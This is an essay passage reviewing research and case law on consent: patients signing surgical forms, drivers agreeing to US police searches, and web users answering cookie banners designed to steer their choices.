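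In 2001 and 2002, researchers from the University of Leicester interviewed 25 women who had recently had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at a large English teaching hospital. Eleven had planned operations and fourteen had emergency ones, but all had signed the same kind of form.

Ten of the women had wanted surgery, often for a long time, and some had struggled to get a doctor to agree to it. They tended to think the doctor was consenting to their request. Six others were in pain or distress and welcomed the operation as a rescue. Another six knew they needed help but felt they had no say in what kind. The remaining three did not want surgery and did not accept that they needed it. The nine women in these last two groups had emergency operations.

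One of the nine saw the form as her chance to refuse. She said she could have screamed or thrown the pen, but she signed. Another said that she had signed the form for her caesarean without consenting to it, which is very close to the distinction between acquiescence and consent. Only one of the 25 refused when a doctor gave her the form. She was a pregnant health professional who feared that removing an ovarian cyst would endanger the fetus, and she later changed her mind.

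*Why do women consent to surgery, even when they don't want to?* (Dixon-Woods, Williams and colleagues, 2006) compares two explanations of why the nine women signed. One comes from interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people behave face to face. Encounters have unspoken rules, and people who break them expect embarrassment or disapproval. In a hospital, the doctor is expected to act as the expert and the patient to cooperate. One woman received the consent form at the doors of the operating theatre, after she had been given a strong painkiller and staff had started taking off her jewellery. To refuse, she would have had to stop preparations that were already under way.

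Dixon-Woods and colleagues doubt that this explanation is enough, and it does seem odd that anyone would accept major surgery to avoid an awkward moment. They find a fuller explanation in the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002). He used "habitus" for the ways of seeing and acting that people learn from their upbringing and social position, which give them a sense of what is and isn't for people like them. His "capital" includes knowledge, connections and prestige as well as money, and its value depends on the setting. A headteacher's authority at school, for example, counts for little when she is in labour. "Symbolic power" is the ability of people with recognised prestige to get others to accept their view of a situation as the way things are, so that they rarely need to threaten anyone.

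On Bourdieu's account, the women signed because they felt it was not their place to object. They had little medical knowledge, and pain and fear weakened whatever confidence they had. One woman said she felt like a naughty schoolgirl in front of a teacher. She thought she probably could have refused, but the doctors had not told her enough to justify saying no. Legally, she did not have to justify a refusal, and Bourdieu explains better than the interactionists why she thought she did.

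His account has a weakness too. If symbolic power makes people accept the doctors' view, these women should have come to believe that they needed surgery, and some plainly did not. Like the Malaysian villagers James Scott described, they complied but kept their own opinion. The one woman who refused was a health professional, who knew the rules of the encounter and also had medical knowledge of her own, so her refusal doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

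American research suggests that well-educated patients defer to doctors too. Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, asked 1,340 adults to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease. More than nine in ten could picture themselves asking questions or discussing their preferences, but only 14 per cent could picture disagreeing with the doctor's recommendation. In focus groups that Frosch and colleagues ran in California the same year, even affluent and well-educated patients feared that doctors would label them "difficult". These findings fit the interactionist explanation rather well, although an imagined consultation is weak evidence of how people behave in a real one.

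The explanations suggest different remedies. A hospital can change the encounter by asking for consent earlier, in a quiet room, with a friend present, but it can do much less about a patient's lifelong sense of her social position.

### What patients think the form is for

The Leicester group also sent questionnaires to patients within a month of surgery at a large teaching hospital. *Patients' perceptions of written consent* (Akkad, Jackson and colleagues, 2006) reports the answers of 732 of them. Forty-six per cent thought consent forms mainly protect hospitals, 68 per cent thought the forms let doctors take control, and only 41 per cent thought the forms made their own wishes known.

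An anaesthetised patient does hand control to the surgeon, and that is part of what she agrees to, so the 68 per cent were not necessarily complaining. The belief that the form protects the hospital is more worrying, because a patient who holds it has less reason to treat the form as a chance to decide anything.

Nine years later, Doherty, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015), in *The consent process*, found similar beliefs among 35 cancer patients and 19 of their relatives and friends at another English hospital. Most thought the form was there to stop them from suing. A hospital consultant among the relatives and friends called it a "get out of jail free card". He was exaggerating, since a signature does not excuse careless surgery. According to the clinicians' reference site GPnotebook, the form is evidence of consent, not a contract, and a patient can change her mind after signing it. Of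 the 25 women in the Leicester interviews, eight knew this, one thought the opposite and five were unsure.

Patients are not wrong about the motives of staff, however. *Written versus verbal consent* (Lawton, Hallowell and colleagues, 2017) studied a British trial of a treatment for women whose placenta had not come out after birth. The rules allowed staff to take spoken consent and collect a signature later, when the woman had recovered. Most of the staff responsible for consent wanted the signature first, partly because they feared litigation, though they said they were comfortable with spoken consent in ordinary care. They also hoped that filling in the form would make women stop and think. But one woman, who could hardly hold her head up, signed by dragging her hand across the page to make a line, which is little evidence that she had thought about the decision.

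About a quarter of the participants in the cancer study believed that patients had to sign for their treatment to go ahead, and Doherty and colleagues conclude that they seem to feel coerced. But people who believe this also believe that they can prevent treatment by refusing to sign. Bad alternatives are not coercion by themselves, and a hospital that withholds chemotherapy from a patient who will not agree to it is respecting her refusal rather than punishing it. The patients quoted in the study do not describe any further penalty.

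Patients in another study took consent seriously but thought their hospital could do it better. *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* (2014) describes a survey of 488 people at a Saudi hospital, who ranked ten possible purposes of consent. When asked what consent is meant to be for, 65 per cent put helping the patient decide among the top three, and only 2.6 per cent put "meaningless routine" there. Fewer, 46 per cent, put helping the patient decide in the top three when asked about actual practice at the hospital.

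### Reading and understanding

*Informed consent for elective and emergency surgery* (Akkad, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) found that women who had emergency operations were less likely than women who had planned ones to have read or understood the consent form, and more likely to feel that they had no choice about signing it. This paper appears to use the same questionnaires as the 2006 one, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

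A later Saudi study with very similar questions, *Evaluation of the surgical informed consent for elective and emergency surgeries*, covered 156 women. When they signed, 65 per cent of the emergency patients were in pain, unwell, drugged or exhausted, compared with 17 per cent of the elective patients. A quarter of the emergency patients wanted more time to think. Yet 84 per cent of the emergency patients were satisfied with the process, and only 7 per cent said they had felt pressured. These figures suggest that not every exhausted woman who signs is reluctant, although a patient can be satisfied without having chosen anything.

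Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues (2019) interviewed 560 surgical patients in nine southern Italian hospitals, within a week or so of surgery, for *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?*, the largest recent survey of who reads the consent form. Everyone who remembered receiving the form had signed it or had a relative sign, but only 52 per cent had read it thoroughly. Another 35 per cent had not wanted to read it. Four in ten had received it on the day of surgery, some of them immediately before the operation. People over 60 were about half as likely to have read it as younger patients. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* reports that nine of 298 women in an Ethiopian hospital had read their forms.

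Agozzino and colleagues also asked 444 patients who had received both written and spoken information whether it had influenced their decision to have surgery. Seventy per cent said it had not. Some of them had presumably decided weeks earlier, after talking to a surgeon, so the form recorded a real choice they had already made. Others may never have thought there was a decision to make. We cannot tell these two groups apart from the survey answers or the signed forms.

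Patients can also sign without knowing what they have agreed to. Byrne, Napier and Cuschieri interviewed 100 patients a few days after surgery at a British hospital for *How informed is signed consent?* (1988), and 27 did not know which organ the surgeon had operated on. Doctors have since become much readier to explain, but a 74-year-old woman whom Doherty and colleagues followed signed for a hysterectomy and "whatever else" and woke up in intensive care after ten hours of surgery. The cancer had spread further than anyone expected. She was glad that the surgeon had removed it all, but two weeks later she was still trying to find out what he had done, and she had to reassure him about the question by telling him that she was a nurse.

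*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviews 14 studies that tested people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials. In most of the studies that asked, well over half knew that they were free to withdraw. Far fewer understood the risks or knew that chance would decide which treatment they got, though the results varied widely. In one Argentine study, 51 per cent rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored highly when tested. In a Canadian study, 10 per cent admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that ordinary patients probably understand even less, because researchers explain more carefully than busy surgeons do. That is plausible, but trials are also harder to understand than simple operations such as a hernia repair.

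If the pattern does carry over to surgery, many patients know they are allowed to refuse but don't know enough to tell when they should. They could stop the operation but would have little ability to judge the request, and that ability is the third condition of a genuine check.

The forms may not be the main obstacle to patients' understanding. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), 275 Romanians read an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and on average answered 6.8 of 8 questions correctly. They were young and mostly university-educated, and none was about to have the procedure. People can evidently follow such a text when they read it at home with nothing at stake. The comparison with hospital patients is loose, but it suggests that hospitals would gain more from changing when and where they ask for consent than from rewriting the form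 again.

### Childbirth

Consent is weakest in labour, where decisions come quickly and staff often ask only for spoken agreement or don't ask at all. Bohren and colleagues (2019) studied births in Ghana, Guinea, Myanmar and Nigeria for the World Health Organization. Their observers recorded 253 episiotomies, which are cuts to widen the opening of the vagina, and in 190 of them (75 per cent) the woman had not consented. When the researchers surveyed women afterwards, the figure was 56 per cent. The observers also found that about one caesarean in eight took place without consent.

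Figures from richer countries more often concern how women felt about the process. *Informal coercion during childbirth*, a national survey in Switzerland, found that only about 30 per cent of women who had an episiotomy felt adequately informed, and 17 per cent felt they had enough time to decide. Even a considerate midwife cannot explain an episiotomy properly in the seconds before she performs it. Of the women who had an emergency caesarean, 37 per cent felt intimidated, while those with planned caesareans mostly felt well informed and agreed with the decision. Feeling intimidated is not the same as having an operation without consent, and an emergency is frightening however well the staff behave.

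Fifteen London women interviewed for *Choice in episiotomy* had heard little about the risks or alternatives and concluded that they had no choice. Some were still happy to agree, but others found the experience distressing. Wilbourne, Hand and colleagues point out that many first-time mothers in the National Health Service will need some intervention. They add that doctors have months of pregnancy in which to discuss planned interventions, but leave consent to emergency procedures until the emergency. Discussing emergency procedures during pregnancy would let a woman think about them while she still can, and know what she was refusing if she later said no. Her earlier yes could not settle the matter, since she might feel differently on the day.

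For *Women's Experience of the Consent Process to Planned Caesarean Section* (2024), Nithiyananthan, Nicholls and colleagues interviewed 18 London women who learned the full surgical risks only on the day of the operation. Women who had asked for a caesarean also worried that the hospital would deny it. A right to refuse surgery doesn't help someone who wants it, because the doctor can also refuse.

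### When patients do refuse

The right to refuse still has value despite these findings. Most of the studies recruited people who had already had the operation, so they were unlikely to include many who had refused one. A man who tells his surgeon that he would rather live with his hernia is never given a consent form. A surgeon who expects that answer may suggest a truss or a year's wait instead, much as Napoleon III dropped his plan to divide Savoy before anyone voted. To measure the effect of the right to refuse, researchers would have to follow patients from the first consultation and record how many never have the operation.

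The courts have upheld refusals in hard cases. In 1996 a pregnant woman known as S, who had dangerously high blood pressure, refused to go into hospital. A social worker and two doctors had her detained under the Mental Health Act, and a judge authorised a caesarean without hearing from her. Two years later the Court of Appeal ruled that the detention and the operation were unlawful. In 2002 the High Court held that a hospital had acted unlawfully by keeping Ms B, who was paralysed, on a ventilator against her wishes. She moved to another hospital, where doctors switched off her ventilator and she died.

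Ms B's refusal stopped her treatment, but only after months of argument about her competence. S won her case only after she had had the caesarean. Doctors who think a refusal is irrational have a strong incentive to doubt the patient's competence, and a patient in labour is in a bad position to argue. But hospitals now know they will probably lose in court if they override a competent adult, which protects even patients who will never sue.

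The law on what doctors must tell patients has also changed. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. There was a 9 or 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed would not be in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

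Under the old rule, a doctor had disclosed enough if a responsible body of other doctors would have said no more. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court abandoned that rule for the disclosure of risks. Doherty and colleagues explain that a doctor must now disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The obstetrician had not told patients about the risk because she expected the information to change their decisions, but under the ruling that is a reason to disclose it.

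Patients can refuse the treatments they are offered, but doctors still have a good deal of control over which treatments patients hear about. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors need only discuss the treatments they consider reasonable, provided that a responsible body of doctors would agree.

The Leicester interviews and those by Doherty and colleagues took place before *Montgomery*, so they may make British hospitals today look worse than they are. The London studies of episiotomy and caesareans came after it and found many of the same problems. Both London studies are small and concern childbirth, so they provide little evidence about other procedures, such as knee surgery.

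Better information changes what patients choose if it comes early enough. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options, gives the likelihood of each outcome and helps patients work out what matters most to them. The Cochrane review of decision aids by Stacey and colleagues (2024) covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. They were also considerably more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. In the 2017 edition of the review, they were about 14 per cent less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result of borderline statistical significance. Decision aids can reduce surgery in this way only where patients who decide against it can stay at home.

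Rewritten forms have had more mixed results. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a systematic review, includes a British project in which patients' understanding of knee replacement rose from 58 to 82 per cent after surgeons added a form written for that operation. In a randomised trial, a similar form improved prostate patients' estimates of the risk of another operation, but not their estimates of the risk of complications in general.

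### Signing out of trust

Many patients do not want to make treatment decisions themselves. Most of those in the cancer study were content to leave them to their doctors, although they wanted to know what was happening. One 76-year-old man said the doctors knew better than he did. If consent is supposed to express a patient's own judgement, his signed consent seems defective.

In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the purpose of consent procedures is to give patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She says no patient can consent to every detail of an operation, since any description leaves something out. More information can't replace trust either, because a patient who studies the survival rates has to trust whoever compiled them. In a 2003 article, "Some Limits of Informed Consent", she adds that patients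 should control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent.

She seems right that trusting a doctor is not a defect in itself. The man of 76 may have good evidence that his doctors are competent, and relying on them can be a considered choice, just as a person may choose a good mechanic and not ask about the gearbox. But the nine reluctant women in Leicester signed although they did not trust the decision, so their signatures can't be defended on the grounds of trust. Since the signed form looks the same in both cases, a doctor who wants to know whether a patient trusts the decision must ask, and make it easy for the patient to say no.

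O'Neill also argues that trust should go to people who deserve it, and a patient's signature does nothing to ensure that. The English breast surgeon Ian Paterson performed incomplete mastectomies, a procedure his peers did not recognise, and operated on people who did not need surgery. His patients signed because they believed what he told them. An official review of his hospital's response, which Doherty and colleagues quote, described a culture in which the patient "is 'consented'" so that the doctor can get on with things. In 2017 a jury convicted Paterson of wounding, since consent he had obtained by lying about the need for surgery was no defence.

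His patients had the right to refuse, but they had no way of knowing that they should. Colleagues who saw his results were best placed to stop him. Some of them raised concerns in 2003, and the hospital suspended him in 2011.

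## Consent to police searches and experiments on compliance

Since *Montgomery*, British doctors have had to tell patients about the risks that matter to them, but an American police officer who asks to search a car does not even have to tell the driver he can refuse.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant or probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. They need neither if the person agrees. An officer who stops a car for a broken tail light can ask to look in the boot on a hunch, and if the driver agrees, prosecutors can use whatever the officer finds. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns quote an estimate that more than 90 per cent of searches without a warrant are based on consent.

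In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court held that consent to a police search must be voluntary, and that judges should consider all the circumstances when deciding whether it was. Whether the person knew he could refuse is only one of those circumstances. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, could not see how people could waive a right without knowing that it existed. In another dissent, which the digital rights group EFF quotes, Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that police would go through a "charade of asking for consent".

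The Court has also said that "acquiescence to a claim of lawful authority" does not count as consent. But lower courts mostly look at how the police behaved, such as whether they drew their guns or raised their voices, and rarely at what the suspect was thinking. In *United States v. Drayton* (2002), three officers boarded a bus during a stopover. One leaned over passengers' shoulders, his face 12 to 18 inches from theirs, and quietly asked some for permission to search. Two men let the police pat them down although both had cocaine taped to their bodies. The Court found that a reasonable passenger would have felt free to refuse.

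In *No Need to Shout*, Nadler (2003) argues that an officer's politeness is poor evidence that someone consented to a search voluntarily. She describes an experiment in which people imagined arriving late for work. When a colleague was speaking, they found "don't be late again" more coercive than "try not to be late again". When the boss was speaking, the wording made no difference, because they heard an order either way.

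### What Ohio drivers believed

Illya Lichtenberg studied drivers' answers to police requests to search their cars for his dissertation, *Voluntary Consent or Obedience to Authority* (1999). He used records of consent searches by the state police in Maryland and the highway patrol in Ohio, and interviewed Ohio drivers. Between 90 and 95 per cent of drivers had agreed, with almost no difference by age, race or sex. Nearly all the interviewees who had agreed thought the officer would have searched the car anyway and would have punished a refusal.

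In *State v. Robinette* (1995), Ohio's supreme court also required a warning, ruling that officers must tell drivers they are free to go before asking to search. The officer in that case had made 786 consent searches in a year, and according to the defence no driver had ever refused him. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice Antonin Scalia replied, "Well, good for him". The Court overturned the requirement in 1996.

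When the rule required officers to tell drivers they were free to leave, the patrol asked to search at least as often as before, and drivers agreed just as often. Most of the drivers who should have heard the warning did not remember it, and most of those who remembered it said that officers often added a threat. But Lichtenberg interviewed only 54 of 799 drivers, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Drivers who were told they could leave also might not have realised that they could refuse the search.

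If the drivers' accounts are typical, their consent was close to ratification. Suppose an officer has no grounds for a search and would let the driver go if he refused. The driver has a veto, but he thinks the officer has already decided to search and that refusing would only annoy an armed man. This false belief takes away his veto as effectively as a change in the law would.

Some drivers who thought refusal was futile were right. Nadler reports that officers searched a few drivers in Lichtenberg's study even though they had refused. When an officer has already decided to search whatever the driver says, a yes makes lawful a search he had no authority to carry out, much as an owner's later approval validates a dealer's unauthorised sale. A driver who says no can at least ask a court to exclude the evidence, but refusal gains an innocent driver very little because there is no evidence to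 exclude.

### Handing over a phone

Sommers and Bohns tested how people respond to an intrusive request from someone with much less authority than a police officer. They brought students into a laboratory at an American university, where a student experimenter in ordinary clothes asked, "can you please unlock your phone and hand it to me?" The experimenter said only that she or he needed to take the phone outside "to check for some things". If the participant agreed, the experimenter left with the phone, waited five seconds and brought it back.

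Across two studies, 209 people faced this request. Other students, whom Sommers and Bohns call forecasters, sat in the same laboratory but only imagined it, and said what they and a reasonable person would do. In the second study, the experimenter told about half of each group that they had the right to refuse and refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

| | Handed over an unlocked phone | Forecasters who said they would | Forecasters who said a reasonable person would |
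|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 97% | 28% | 14% |
| Study 2, no notice | 90% | 12% | 27% |
| Study 2, notice of the right to refuse | 83% | 30% | 39% |

In the first study, 56 of the 103 people who received the request handed over their phones without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked what it was for. The 103 rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while forecasters expected to feel freer, at 4.1.

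Of the people who received the notice, 81 per cent knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not. But they did not feel significantly freer, and the fall in compliance from 90 to 83 per cent was not statistically significant. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, and that telling them they can refuse does not remove the awkwardness of saying no.

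That conclusion is a little too strong for the numbers. Nine of the 53 people who received the notice refused, compared with five of the 52 who did not receive it. By a rough calculation, these figures are compatible with anything from a slight rise in compliance to a fall of about 20 percentage points. So notice may help some people refuse, but even a fall of 20 points would leave about seven in ten handing over their phones, far more than reformers hope for.

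Sommers and Bohns suggest several reasons for the high compliance. The participants may have deferred to the experimenter's authority, as many patients defer to their doctors. They may have wanted to avoid implying that she was untrustworthy. Or they may have complied without thinking, as people may when they habitually approve an AI agent's actions.

The students may not have minded handing over their phones. They may have trusted a university to do nothing terrible with them, and forecasters may overestimate how much they care about privacy. Sommers and Bohns admit that their design cannot settle whose answers reflect people's true preferences. But at least some of the students did something they themselves considered unreasonable. Sommers and Bohns point out that in the second study, 17 people who had handed over their phones thought a reasonable person would have refused, while only five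 who had refused thought a reasonable person would have agreed.

A police mailing in Ridgewood, New Jersey, suggests that the officer's presence matters. According to Nadler, police there mailed consent forms to 2,700 households with teenagers, asking for permission to enter and search the home if they received a report of underage drinking. Only 20 households returned a signed form. The comparison with drivers is loose because people ignore a lot of mail, but a household could refuse by doing nothing, while a driver has to refuse an officer in person.

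### How refusal looks from outside

The forecasters sat in the same room as the people who received the request and saw the same experimenter, but they still greatly underestimated compliance. Psychologists call this an empathy gap. While calm, people find it hard to imagine how they will act when afraid or embarrassed.

Judges are in the forecasters' position because they read about a polite request months later and ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. During the argument in *Drayton*, Scalia asked why it should matter that a policeman was at the front of the bus, since another officer had made clear he was asking for permission. Judges may be better at this than students, but if they make the same mistake, it will consistently favour the police.

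The gap extends beyond phones and students. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked some people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones, and asked others to predict whether they would agree. Only 27 per cent of the forecasters said they would, but 92 per cent of those who received the request did. Sommers and Bohns found a similar gap for searches of purses and backpacks, and again in a more representative sample, even when they paid forecasters for accurate predictions.

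People also underestimate how often drivers agree. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police recorded 16,228 requests to search drivers and three refusals. For the 2019 paper, Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people online a dollar for guessing the number of drivers who had agreed, and the average guess was 65 per cent. Three refusals is suspiciously few, so officers may not have recorded every refusal. In Illinois, where the law requires police to record refusals, 85 per cent of white drivers, 87 per cent of Black drivers and 90 per cent of Hispanic drivers agreed when asked in 2017.

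Black and white drivers consent at similar rates, so racial differences in consent searches come mainly from whom the police ask, which telling drivers their rights would not change. In data from seven states between 2011 and 2015, the odds of a consent search after a stop were 2.2 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers.

### Limits on the officer who asks

New Jersey tried warnings for much longer than Ohio. In 1975 its supreme court ruled that consent was valid only if the person knew he could refuse, and the state police began to use written consent forms. By 2002, 95 per cent of drivers were still agreeing to searches. The court then ruled in *State v. Carty* that officers could not ask to search a stopped car unless they had reasonable suspicion they could put into words. Hawaii, Minnesota and Rhode Island have also restricted consent searches.

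Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause, and Sommers and Bohns warn that officers can meet it too easily by mentioning "furtive movements" or a high-crime area. They advise New Jersey to keep checking what the police actually do.

Three cities kept consent searches but made officers do more before carrying one out.

| City | Requirement | Consent searches before | Consent searches after | Other searches |
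|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayetteville, 2012 | Written consent | 4.2 a month per 10,000 residents | 0.22 a month per 10,000 residents | Probable-cause searches also fell |
| Durham, 2014 | Written consent | 62 a month | 29 a month | Probable-cause searches rose from 31 to 80 a month |
| Austin, October 2012 | Written consent, a stated reason and a supervisor's approval | 367 in 2012 | 150 in 2013 and 96 in 2014 | Almost unchanged in 2013, up 4% in 2014 |

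Consent searches fell most in Fayetteville, North Carolina, a city of about 210,000 people, from nearly ninety a month to roughly five. Epp and Erhardt (2020), in *The use and effectiveness of investigative police stops*, say they cannot tell whether officers stopped asking or drivers started refusing.

Most of the change probably came from the officers. If nine in ten drivers had agreed before the reform, and officers had kept asking just as often, only about one in twenty would have agreed afterwards. New Jersey's drivers also had forms, and 95 per cent of them agreed. It seems much more likely that Fayetteville's officers stopped asking, especially since the city had been pressing them to change for months. The city council had already voted to make officers document a reason for each request (WUNC, *Fayetteville Police Change Search Procedures*, 2011). Valencia (2014) quotes a source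 who credited "a new culture within the police department".

This seems to have done the city little harm. Epp and Erhardt found no significant change in homicides. After allowing for trends over time, they also found no significant fall in how often searches turned up contraband such as drugs, although a simpler comparison in their appendix does show a fall.

The results were different in Durham, in the same state. *Summary of Durham Stops and Searches Before and After Written Consent Policy* (Baumgartner, Epp and Shoub, 2015) compared the six months before the reform with the six months after. Consent searches fell by more than half, but probable cause searches rose by a larger number, so the monthly total rose from 102 to 122. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about whether that increase is statistically significant. Some officers may previously have asked for consent even when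 they had probable cause, because consent was easier to defend in court. Others may have started to claim probable cause where they had none. Either way, drivers often lost the ability to refuse a search.

Police in Austin introduced written consent for searches in 2004. Grits for Breakfast's *Austin* (2005), a post on an advocate's blog, reports that consent searches then fell by 63 per cent, and concludes that 63 per cent of drivers refuse when they know they can. But that figure measures the fall in searches, not how many drivers refused. The police chief and city manager had also promised to cut consent searches by 40 per cent, so part of the fall may have come from officers asking less often.

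The reform did not last. Nicklas reports in *Austin Police Adopt Stricter Rules for Searches, But Enforcement Is Key* that the police recorded 473 consent searches in 2009 and 1,118 in 2010. Officers often obtained consent on video without making clear that drivers could refuse. The department then introduced the stricter policy of 2012. The Austin Police Department's *2013 Annual Racial Profiling Report* (2014) attributes the later fall in consent searches to the chief's instructions as well as to the supervisor's approval and the driver's signature. Its *2014 Annual Racial Profiling Report* (2015) shows little sign of the switch seen in Durham, since other searches rose less than traffic stops did.

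A written consent form informs the driver, but it also makes work for the officer and leaves a record. The Durham Police Department's *Consent to Search Form* has a box to tick if the driver refuses and a line for the officer's signature. An officer with only a hunch may decide the search isn't worth the trouble. But the form can also help the officer. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Obtaining Written Consent for Searches* (2023) lists signed forms among the evidence prosecutors may use to prove consent was voluntary, and Sommers and Bohns note that courts tend to treat a warning as conclusive. A driver who signs because he is frightened may find it harder to challenge the search than if he had only nodded.

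Limits on police requests for consent avoid this problem, because they protect people who would never dare to refuse. They also take little away from anyone who wants a search. EFF would ban requests to search phones at traffic stops but allow them in less coercive settings, where a suspect might want to show location data that proves he was elsewhere.

But a rule that stops the officer from asking doesn't give the driver any more power over him. In Austin, the new veto belonged to the supervisor, who could refuse over the radio, while a driver had to refuse an armed officer standing at the car window. The supervisor also worked for the same department as the officer, and Austin's police monitor, Margot Frasier, doubted that all supervisors took the job seriously. Nicklas reports that the department did not record how often supervisors or drivers turned down requests.

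## Online consent: cookie banners, tracking prompts and paying to refuse

A company that wants to track people online writes its own question, decides where the buttons go, and can test versions until more people agree, whereas a police officer who wants to search a car has to ask in words that a judge may later examine.

Most tracking on the web relies on cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep track of what is in a shopper's basket or keep a user logged in. Others belong to advertising companies, which can recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and learn that one person has been reading about diabetes and shopping for a pram.

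In the European Union, a site must get the visitor's consent before it stores any cookie it doesn't strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires this consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Many sites buy a ready-made banner from a specialist firm, which records each answer and passes it to advertisers. But the site's owner chooses the banner's settings and usually earns more if visitors agree.

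The law also determines what happens when a visitor ignores the banner. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), ignoring it counts as a refusal in Germany and Spain but leaves the visitor opted in to tracking in California.

### How design changes the answer

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. When the banner was in the bottom left corner of the screen, 37 per cent of visitors clicked on it, compared with 3 per cent when it was a bar across the top.

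Pre-ticked boxes had an even larger effect. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as marketing and analytics, with a box for each. Of those who answered, 84 per cent accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, but only 0.16 per cent did when they had to tick them themselves. The gap was similar in data from about three million users of a commercial banner company, at 99 per cent against 6 per cent. Hardly anyone changed the boxes, so these acceptance rates are weak evidence of what visitors wanted. When Utz and colleagues asked people why they had clicked, 44 of 61 said the banner annoyed them.

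Pre-ticked boxes are unlawful in the EU, but sites can also make refusing harder by hiding the button. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites and found that only 12.6 per cent made it as easy to reject all tracking as to accept it. They then gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to their ordinary browsing. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Afterwards, 25 of the 40 said their answers did not fully match the privacy settings they wanted.

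The sample was small, at forty mostly young and well-educated people, but two larger experiments support the finding. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin used a similar extension with 563 Americans, who visited twenty assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. When the first page of the banner showed all the options, people refused 24 per cent of the time on the assigned sites and 14 per cent in ordinary browsing. Hiding the refuse button cut these rates by 17.8 and 9.4 percentage points. Acceptance rose by only 8 points on the assigned sites and 5 in ordinary browsing, because some people closed the banner or chose individual settings instead.

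The other experiment took place in France, where the data protection regulator wanted evidence for its rules. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) asked 3,947 people to look up facts on three invented shopping sites. Each person saw one of six banners on the first two sites, and everyone saw the neutral banner on the third.

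| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or chose their own settings on the first site | Did so on the third site |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with equal buttons | 17% | 19% |
| Refusal only on a second page | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" button highlighted | 18% | About the same |
| "Decline" button highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% |
| Buttons that mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |

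People who had twice seen a banner with no refuse button on the first page were about half as likely to refuse when a third banner made refusing easy. They had apparently learned to click "accept". The third banner appeared only minutes after the first, so the effect may fade over time.

Highlighting the "accept" button made no difference in France and little in the American experiment. Other colour schemes might still have an effect. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that experiments have tried only a few of the many ways to make one button stand out.

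The three banners at the bottom of the table also steer people, but towards refusal. The 47 per cent refusal rate on a banner that warns of tracking is therefore hardly better evidence of what people want than the 96 per cent acceptance rate on a firm's banner. Bielova and colleagues reply that these refusal rates are close to what people said in a survey, where 31 per cent were unwilling to share their data in any way and others had reservations. But the participants took the survey after seeing the banners, and similar totals do not mean that the people who refused were the ones who objected in the survey. The satisfaction figures are more telling, as 78 per cent of those who declined were satisfied with their choice, compared with 48 per cent of those who accepted.

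Many people agree even when refusing is easy. Farronato and colleagues found that with a neutral banner, 61 per cent of answers in ordinary browsing were acceptances. Most participants could explain the main benefits and costs of sharing data, but 52 per cent wrongly thought that closing the banner meant refusing. American sites normally treat closing it as acceptance, so this mistake can keep people from refusing just as a missing reject button can.

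### Whether refusal stops the tracking

A website may still collect data from visitors who refuse cookies. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of those that offered a way to reject cookies, 65.4 per cent probably collected data from visitors who had used it. These visitors are in much the same position as a patient whose hospital operates even if he refuses, except that they will probably never find out.

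Regulators have had more success with consent buttons than with what sites do after the click. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 sites for nine months and found that the share with a visible "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points after enforcement action. Inspectors can easily see when a button is missing, but they need technical tests to find out what a site does after someone clicks it.

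The American law professor Daniel Solove doubts that better banners can solve the problem. He has studied privacy for 25 years and says he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about it. To judge one company's request, he would have to question its engineers and read its risk assessments and data-sharing contracts, then do the same for thousands of other companies. He concludes that consent to data collection is nearly always a fiction.

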